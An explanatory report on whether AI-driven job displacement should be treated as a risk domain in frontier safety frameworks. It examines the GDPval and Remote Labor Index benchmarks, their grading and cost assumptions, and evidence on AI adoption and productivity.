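# Economic disruption and labor substitution as a domain for AI risk assessment

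## What it would mean to treat job automation as an AI risk

Before releasing their most capable models, AI developers test them for a few dangers, usually help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers also measure how well their models do ordinary paid work, with tests such as GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations. Economic disruption, meaning large and fast losses of paid work to AI, would be a new kind of danger to test for, and a test like GDPval would then serve as a safety test as well as a measure of usefulness.

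### How a frontier safety framework works

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer publishes its rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A few cover manipulation or unlawful discrimination as well as the usual dangers, but none lists the automation of work in general.

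OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the whole procedure, which starts with naming a danger. A risk domain is a category of danger that a framework or law requires developers to assess, and OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It reserves the list for dangers that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also applies further criteria before adding a category.

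For each danger, OpenAI then writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a severe harm. In rough outline, the biological threat model describes someone with a basic technical background who wants to carry out an attack but lacks the expertise. An AI model provides that expertise, including help with laboratory work. The attacker makes a known biological agent, and because many more people can now do the same, such attacks become more likely and more frequent.

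The threat model is the basis for a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability that triggers predetermined safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI has two thresholds per category. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. This improvement over what people can do without the model is called uplift. A model reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

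Testing comes next, both during development and before release. In biology this is a misuse assessment, which tests how much a model helps someone who intends harm. Testers can ask the model expert questions and grade its answers, or give novices a relevant task with and without the model and compare the results. They also try to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted effort would make it look safer than it is.

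OpenAI commits to safeguards that apply if the model crosses a threshold, which people in the field call an if-then commitment. At High, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before outside release, and tighter security around the model. At Critical, it halts further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

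OpenAI invoked the Critical level for the first time on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the release. By then it was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

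Developers act on a threshold without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several companies that applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed one. In this system, a warning sign is reason enough for precaution, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

The promises also vary in strength. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Some of these promises are also becoming legal requirements. California's Senate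 Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers catastrophic risks.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The example of a bookkeeper at a plumbing firm with thirty employees can illustrate the economic terms used in this subject.

A task is one piece of work with a recognizable result, such as matching the month's bank statement against a firm's records. A bookkeeper who does this also enters invoices, runs the payroll, chases customers who pay late, notices when a supplier has billed twice, and explains to the owner why cash will be short in March. Her job is all the work she does for her employer, including duties nobody wrote down, such as answering when the tax office calls. Her occupation is bookkeeping, the category that includes her job and others like it.

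Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If bookkeeping consisted of ten tasks and a model could do or speed up seven, the occupation would be 70% exposed, even if no bookkeeper used the model. Bengio and colleagues likewise call a job exposed if AI can technically perform or complement its tasks. Because the figure combines tasks that a model could take over with tasks that it could help a bookkeeper finish faster, a high number is not a forecast of layoffs.

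Labor substitution is AI doing work that people would otherwise have been paid to do. Suppose a plumbing firm uses AI to enter its invoices and match its bank statements, which used to take its bookkeeper ten paid hours a week. The AI has substituted for ten hours of weekly labor, but the bookkeeper may not lose anything. The owner might ask her to spend those hours chasing late payments, which she used to squeeze in at the end of the month.

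Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring that labor substitution causes. The owner of a firm that automates some of its bookkeeping could cut his bookkeeper to four days a week. He could also keep her on full pay and leave the post empty when she retires, or the firm could double in size without hiring a second bookkeeper. In the last two cases nobody is fired and layoff statistics don't change, but a younger person does not get a job that would have existed. Across the occupation, the number of bookkeepers could still hold steady or rise if cheaper bookkeeping attracted enough small firms that used to manage without a bookkeeper.

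### The question, and the three claims inside it

The question is whether safety assessments should treat a model's measured ability to do paid work as a warning sign, as they do its ability to help make a weapon.

The procedure for assessing biological weapons risk carries over fairly well to job automation, at least as far as setting a threshold. In the case of bookkeeping, the danger would be mass displacement, and the threat model would describe how a model that does bookkeeping well contributes to it. The test would be an occupational task evaluation, in which a model does tasks taken from real jobs and graders compare its work with a professional's. The usual result is a win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which graders judge the model's work at least as good as the professional's. A threshold might be some high rate across a large number of occupations.

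The safeguards are where it gets awkward. A developer can train a model to refuse a request for help with a pathogen. It can hardly train one to refuse to match a bank statement, which is what the customer is paying for. No single user has done anything wrong, either. The plumbing firm is saving money in a perfectly ordinary way, and harm on a large scale would come only from millions of such decisions together. This is a structural risk, one that arises from many ordinary uses with no attacker and no malfunction. Bengio and colleagues place labor market effects in a similar class, which they call systemic risks. (The EU's AI Act uses that phrase more broadly, for large-scale harms from general-purpose models.)

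Frameworks already track the automation of one kind of work, AI R&D, which is the research and engineering that produces better AI. OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement at the point where a model is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher. This threshold concerns the ability to do a job, but OpenAI is worried about how fast AI could then progress and that humans could lose control of that progress, rather than about the engineers' employment.

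People on both sides of the question tend to run three separate claims together.

One claim, about displacement, is that AI will eliminate jobs. The relevant evidence is data on employment, hours, hiring and pay. It matters whether the claim is about particular jobs or the total. Few would deny that some bookkeepers will lose work to software, but whether there will be less paid work overall is much more contested. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the dispute among economists to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

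Treating job automation as an AI risk could also mean claiming that the loss of work could be severe enough to rank with the dangers that developers already track. Ordinary job loss would not meet that standard. Workers have lived through earlier waves of automation, often with real hardship, and in the longer run many saw their wages rise strongly. To rank with a biological attack, the loss would have to be much larger or much faster, or do damage that later growth could not repair. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does leave room for economic damage. As a rough calculation, if six million workers who each earn $50,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $300 billion in pay. But part of that sum would go to employers as savings or to customers as lower prices, so it is arguable how much of it counts as damage to the economy rather than a transfer between groups.

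The remaining claim is that testing models is a useful way to foresee losses from job automation. A useful test has to give early warning, track the harm people fear, and add to what a labor ministry could learn from payrolls and job advertisements. Bengio and colleagues write that tests on real work tasks may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages, though such tests can give some indication of which tasks, occupations and sectors are most likely to be affected.

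A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. An economist can expect AI to displace many bookkeepers and still consider that a matter for employment policy rather than a safety framework. Someone else may fear an economic catastrophe but think model tests are useless for predicting it, because what employers decide to do matters more than what models can do. Another may think a catastrophe is unlikely and still want the tests. OpenAI reasons similarly about its existing categories, noting that a new kind of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

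### From a test score to a response

Five links connect a test score to a decision that someone might take because of it: capability, adoption, displacement, severe harm and response.

The tests measure capability. If a model has a win-or-tie rate of 80% on bookkeeping tasks, graders found its work at least as good as a professional's on four tasks in five. A plumbing firm can't tell from that rate which of next month's bookkeeping tasks the model will do worse than a professional, or how much it will cost to have someone check the work.

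Adoption means the firm uses the model in its work. The software has to connect to the bank, the owner has to trust it with the payroll, and someone has to take the blame for a wrong tax return. Arranging all this can take years while the model stays at 80%, or months if firms are in a hurry.

The bookkeeper is displaced if the firm then pays for fewer hours of human work and new demand for bookkeeping, or for other work the bookkeeper can do, does not make up the difference.

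Severe harm would take more than the decline of one occupation. Such declines are familiar, and the workers can move to neighboring occupations. The worry is that those occupations will shrink at the same time, so that a bookkeeper who retrains as a payroll administrator finds that work already automated too. A common measure of the aggregate change is the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. When a firm replaces $40,000 of wages with a $5,000 subscription, the other $35,000 goes to its owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. If enough firms do this and the workers find no comparable jobs, the labor share falls. People who live on wages then have less to spend, and perhaps less influence as well.

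The probabilities of the links multiply, so two people can agree about what models can do and still disagree widely about the overall risk. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a 90% chance that models will soon do most office tasks well, a 70% chance that firms then adopt them quickly, a 50% chance that large net displacement follows, and a 20% chance that the displacement leads to severe harm. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 6%. Near-certainty about capability therefore still leaves much uncertain, and even a skeptic about the later links can arrive at a probability that few people would call negligible for a harm of that size.

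A response to job automation is any action taken to address it, such as a developer slowing a release, a government extending unemployment insurance, or a statistical office collecting better data. A response prepared in advance needs a trigger, which is a measured value, such as a particular unemployment rate, at which the response begins. An unemployment rate is solid evidence, but it rises only after workers such as bookkeepers have lost their jobs. A score on a test of AI capability could give years of notice, but it would also raise more false alarms, because any of the later steps between capability and job loss might not happen.

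## How tests of occupational work are built and scored

OpenAI built GDPval to measure what models can do at work before employers adopt them. Statistics on AI adoption and economic growth come too late for that, since technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models directly on tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States.

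### Choosing the occupations

The team began with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. Within each sector they took the five occupations with the largest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. (Retail has only four.)

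GDPval classifies an occupation as computer work if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, are digital. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labeled each task as digital or not. Tasks that O*NET rates as more frequent, important and relevant have more weight.

GDPval selected occupations by total wages. Its list includes software developers, lawyers, financial managers, and accountants and auditors, but not bookkeepers. It also includes registered nurses, but because GDPval has no physical tasks, it can cover only the part of nursing done at a screen. A test designed to warn of displacement might have used a different criterion, such as whether workers have few other occupations to move to.

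### Writing the tasks

OpenAI hired people from each occupation with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each turned work from their own experience into a task consisting of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product a professional made in response. Other professionals then reviewed every task at least three times, and the writers revised it between reviews. AI models also screened the tasks for problems, such as work that seemed likely to take only five minutes.

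The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI released the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from these. The median public task takes a professional five hours, worth about $175 at typical wages, and the longest takes 100 hours. The public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks the authors counted, or 14%.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, summarizes a public task in which the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model gets a prospective client's request for a quote and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to produce the quote as an Excel file. The quote must meet certain World Health Organization standards, which the model has to find on the web. The task ends when the model hands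 in the file, so it doesn't include any negotiation with the client afterward.

### Grading the work

A grader from the same occupation looks at the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI had each model do every public task three times and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

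The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the style of the work, so graders could sometimes guess which model had produced it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, averaged over many pairs of verdicts. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%. Graders who picked a winner by coin toss would average 50%, so a single verdict is fairly weak evidence.

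Averaging over many comparisons removes much of this noise, but not preferences that the graders share. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest scorer at launch, did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, including correct calculations. A firm that mainly needs accurate accounts might rank the two models differently than the graders did.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the rate at which human graders agreed with each other. Its agreement was lower when it judged strong OpenAI models. The grader is built on GPT-5, and earlier research had found that models tend to favor their own answers. OpenAI offers it as a cheap approximation and still recommends human graders.

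### What the win-or-tie rate leaves out

The best win-or-tie rate at launch was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe the models as approaching parity with professionals.

When some comparisons end in ties, parity corresponds to a win-or-tie rate above 50%. If two equally good accountants do the same tasks and graders call 14% of the comparisons a tie, each accountant wins 43% of the time and has a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

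The rate also counts every loss equally. To see how bad the losses were, OpenAI asked additional professionals to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. They rated roughly another 26% bad and unfit for use. They most often judged the work usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better after all.

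A model may produce a good deal of usable work despite a modest win-or-tie rate, and a high rate doesn't rule out a few terrible mistakes. For example, if a model loses 60 of 100 tasks and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, it makes about two catastrophic mistakes per hundred tasks. If those mistakes are wrong diagnoses, they could easily cost more than the other 98 tasks save.

Results also varied by sector, which averages across occupations don't show. At launch, the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale tasks, while every model had a low rate in some other sectors. The models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

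### The cost of checking and redoing

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals and at about 1/474 of the cost. These figures assume that nobody checks the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when a professional tries the model first, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

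where M is the time the model takes, R is the time she spends reviewing, H is the time she needs to do the task unaided, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For w the authors use the model's win rate.

On the public tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task (H) and 109 minutes to review the model's output (R). GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the calculation assumes the professional does the task herself the other 61% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes her 1.12 times as fast as she would be without the model. The same calculation in dollars, with $361 for doing the task, $86 for reviewing the output and under a dollar for the model, gives about $307, a saving of 15%.

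She could also ask the model to try again before she takes over. With up to n attempts, her expected time is

(M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

Two attempts with GPT-5 reduce the expected time to about 333 minutes. If the professional never takes over and keeps trying the model until the work is acceptable, the expected time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working unaided. The speeds below come from the same calculation for four OpenAI models. They are relative to an unaided professional, so a value under 1 means that using the model takes longer than working without it.

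| Model | Win rate | No checking | One attempt, then redo | Repeat until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A single attempt saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% with GPT-5's figures. The savings grow as w rises, but review time limits them. If w rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the professional would work 2.3 times as fast as she would without the model. If the model never failed and she still spent 109 minutes checking each deliverable, she would work 3.6 times as fast. To save much more labor than that, a firm would have to check faster or stop checking.

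Several of the inputs are debatable. The formula for repeated attempts treats each attempt as independent, but a model may well fail the same task twice for the same reason. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve her instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. They leave out both the cost of catastrophic mistakes and the time firms already spend reviewing human work. The professionals reported the task times themselves, and other experts checked them. Elsewhere, the paper gives the mean time for the public tasks as 9.5 hours rather than 404 minutes, which would raise GPT-5's one-attempt speedup from 1.12 to about 1.24.

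### Scores since launch

By February 2026, the best rate OpenAI had reported was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for its own GPT-5.2 Pro. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score had risen from 47.6% to 84.9% in well under a year.

It is hard to tell how comparable the scores behind that rise are. The launch scores came from the 220 public tasks, with three human graders for each attempt. Brand and Burnham noted in February that OpenAI had not stated how many people judged the later runs. They also found that about 5% of the tasks had become easier over time. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. Since the tasks are public, developers could also train on similar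 ones. These problems seem unlikely to account for a rise of 37 percentage points, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports Elo ratings instead of the earlier win-or-tie rate. The ratings come from GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748. As in chess, the gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other.

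Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes v2.1, the current version of GDPval-AA. It has 220 tasks, the same number as OpenAI's public set, but a panel of AI judges grades the models' deliverables by comparing them in pairs. Ratings are scaled so that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 1,600. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary source, the June 2026 version instead set the professionals' own work at about 1,000.

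If the professionals' baseline is 1,000, the ratings in OpenAI's July table look too high. GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494, and by the standard Elo formula a 494-point lead means an expected score of about 94% against the professionals, counting a tie as half a win. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for the same model, even with ties counted as full wins. The difference could come from the AI judges or from the software in which the model worked.

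OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its next flagship model, lists no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra and found that it scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, although it beat Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index and gained about 90 points on a test of multi-week office projects. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it stopped working sooner.

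A low score might reflect little effort rather than little ability, which would matter a good deal if scores were used to trigger a safeguard. Setup also affects scores. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files carefully and view them as images before submitting them. A work test used for safety would need testers to be as thorough as they are in biology.

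### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released a rival test in October 2025 that uses whole freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought copies of their past projects for an average of $41 each. Each copy included the brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. After adding some projects from other sources and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240.

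One project requires using photographs to make a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of the product's features. Another requires arranging "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so developers cannot train on them.

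Three people compare each of the AI's deliverables with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the AI's work must fulfill the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be something a reasonable client would accept as the work they ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. It resembles GDPval's win-or-tie rate but also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work.

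Evaluators agreed 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders, but almost every AI deliverable failed when the benchmark launched. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree about better work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

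The best system at launch, an AI agent product called Manus, scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. In one failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

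By July 2026 the best rate was about 16%, up from a previous best of 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported the top figure as 16.1%.

Some of this increase comes from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. In the new runs, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have cut many projects short. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 worked under similar conditions and did much worse than Fable 5, so the model probably made a large difference.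 Fable 5's $150 budget is not far below the freelancers' median price of $200.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge ranked the models almost correctly but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A person who opened the 3D file could see this at once. These errors are a reason to be cautious about high ratings from AI judges on GDPval-AA as well, at least as measures of how models compare with people.

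### Why the two tests give such different figures

GPT-5.5 has a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval and an automation rate of 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. If a safety framework set a threshold at 50%, the model would far exceed it on GDPval but fall far below it on the Remote Labor Index.

The kind of work tested explains much of the gap. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and the usual product is a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index leans heavily toward design, video, audio and 3D modeling, partly because evaluators had to judge the results by looking or listening in a web browser. That requirement ruled out back-end software development, for example. Models are much better with text than with images and sound, and they have trouble checking work they have to watch or click through. Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of all computer work,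 so the two figures are not high and low estimates of the same quantity.

Freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but their length probably explains less of the models' low scores than the type of work does. A longer project has more parts that can go wrong. If a project had ten parts, and a model had an 85% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole project only about 20% of the time. Brand and Burnham cite the longer completion times as one reason for the low scores. But the Center for AI Safety later found that longer projects in its collection were no more likely to fail than shorter ones. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

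The grading standards also differ. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two deliverables and can prefer the model's even if neither is very good. On the Remote Labor Index, work fails if a client would send it back. The origin of the tasks may matter as well, since professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for a test, while most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects existed before anyone considered giving them to an AI.

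### Limits that the authors state

Both tests give the model one set of instructions and no further guidance. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what the task is often takes effort at work. They tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

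The GDPval paper calls the test a limited first version. Thirty tasks cannot represent an occupation, and the set leaves out manual work, communication with other people, proprietary software, and anything that depends on personal data or on knowledge that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. Several of these make up most of a bookkeeper's week. Good human grading is expensive, which limits how often anyone can repeat the test.

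Mazeika and colleagues list similar gaps. Their collection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They write that an AI that completed every project in the collection might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they left out.

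## Why a high test score does not mean a lost job

A bookkeeper may keep her job even if a model matches professionals on a test of bookkeeping tasks. The test covers only part of her work, her employer has to adopt the model and reorganize around it before it can replace her, and cheaper bookkeeping may attract more customers.

### From a test score to a working week

Suppose the tasks in a test fill 24 of a bookkeeper's 40 hours a week, and a model does acceptable work on 85% of them, or about 20 hours' worth. She still has to check all of the model's work, and the professionals in GDPval took about 27% as long to review a task as to do it. At that rate, she spends 6.5 hours checking and another 3.6 redoing the failures, so she saves about 14 hours, or 35% of her week.

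The same score can lead to a job loss at one firm and not at another. If AI saves a bookkeeper 35% of a 40-hour week, or 14 hours, a plumbing firm with only one bookkeeper still needs her for the other 26. A larger firm with three bookkeepers who each save 14 hours could manage with two, since about 78 hours of work would remain each week.

The test also provides no evidence about the other 16 hours. AI might help with some of that work too, but a firm would have to find out for itself.

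### Reliability and bottlenecks

Many jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. If a process has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all of them right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. To get the whole process right 95% of the time, the system would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the result. In practice, errors often cluster in the same difficult cases, leaving more of the others error-free. A person who catches and fixes half the errors along the way would raise the success rate from 36% to 60%. The Center for AI Safety also found that longer freelance projects failed no more often than shorter ones, which is another reason not to treat the formula as a forecast.

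The economist Michael Kremer used similar multiplication in a 1993 theory of production, which he named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

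The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is her productivity, a, times the hours she spends on it. Her output is

(a × h/n)ⁿ

If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, a bookkeeper who divides 40 hours equally among ten tasks spends four hours on each. If AI takes over five tasks, she has eight hours for each of the other five, and in this model the quality of her work on them doubles. Total output rises as long as the AI's work is more than half as good as hers was on those tasks. Partial automation can then make her more valuable to the firm and raise her pay.

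The doubling is generous, since spending twice as long on a payroll doesn't make it twice as good. It is more plausible for chasing late payments, where extra hours can bring in more money.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, because they simply add up the risk to each task. The number of tasks in a job also matters. aleximas compares a management consultant, who does research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. The consultant is more exposed to AI, but a company that automates driving has little need for the driver. GDPval has no physical tasks, so its scores would not reflect the risk to the driver's job.

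### What happened when software developers adopted AI

AI use is most advanced in software development, so the field offers some of the best evidence on how much of a gain in speed turns into more finished work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much each developer could use them.

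In April 2026, the tenth month, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer adopted AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually with use.

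The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, since few companies offer such favorable conditions.

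Review became the bottleneck because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded by automating much of the review. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterward, but that measure misses many kinds of defects.

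The study doesn't measure job losses, but its figures imply that the number of developers submitting code rose by about half, since total volume grew 3.1-fold and volume per developer only 2.09-fold. Some of the additional developers may have been managers who had rarely written code before. Output per developer doubled, but the company did not use this to get the same amount of code from half as many people.

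AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

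Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions. A simplified version of their production function, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

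Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that developers produce with AI, H is the human effort at the next stage, and Y is what comes out of that stage. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the amount of code raises Y by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26% unless human effort also increased.

These estimates come from public code and may not apply to software that companies write for their own use, let alone to bookkeeping. They also describe a period when people still did most of the work at the later stages.

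### How many firms use AI, and for what

Most employers are much less committed to AI than the software company in He and colleagues' study. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of US businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, around 14% in retail, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

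In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so these rates are not comparable with earlier ones. AI use has grown modestly since then. TechInformed, citing a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports a rate of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, close to what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

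Other surveys give much higher figures, largely because they count different things. The Census rate gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, uses survey data to show that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. People may also use AI for work when their employer has not adopted it. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 reported using generative AI for work.

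A firm can use AI without changing how it works. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey in which 86% of owners used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners had attended a Goldman Sachs business program, so they are not typical of small businesses. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help workers with tasks rather than to replace them.

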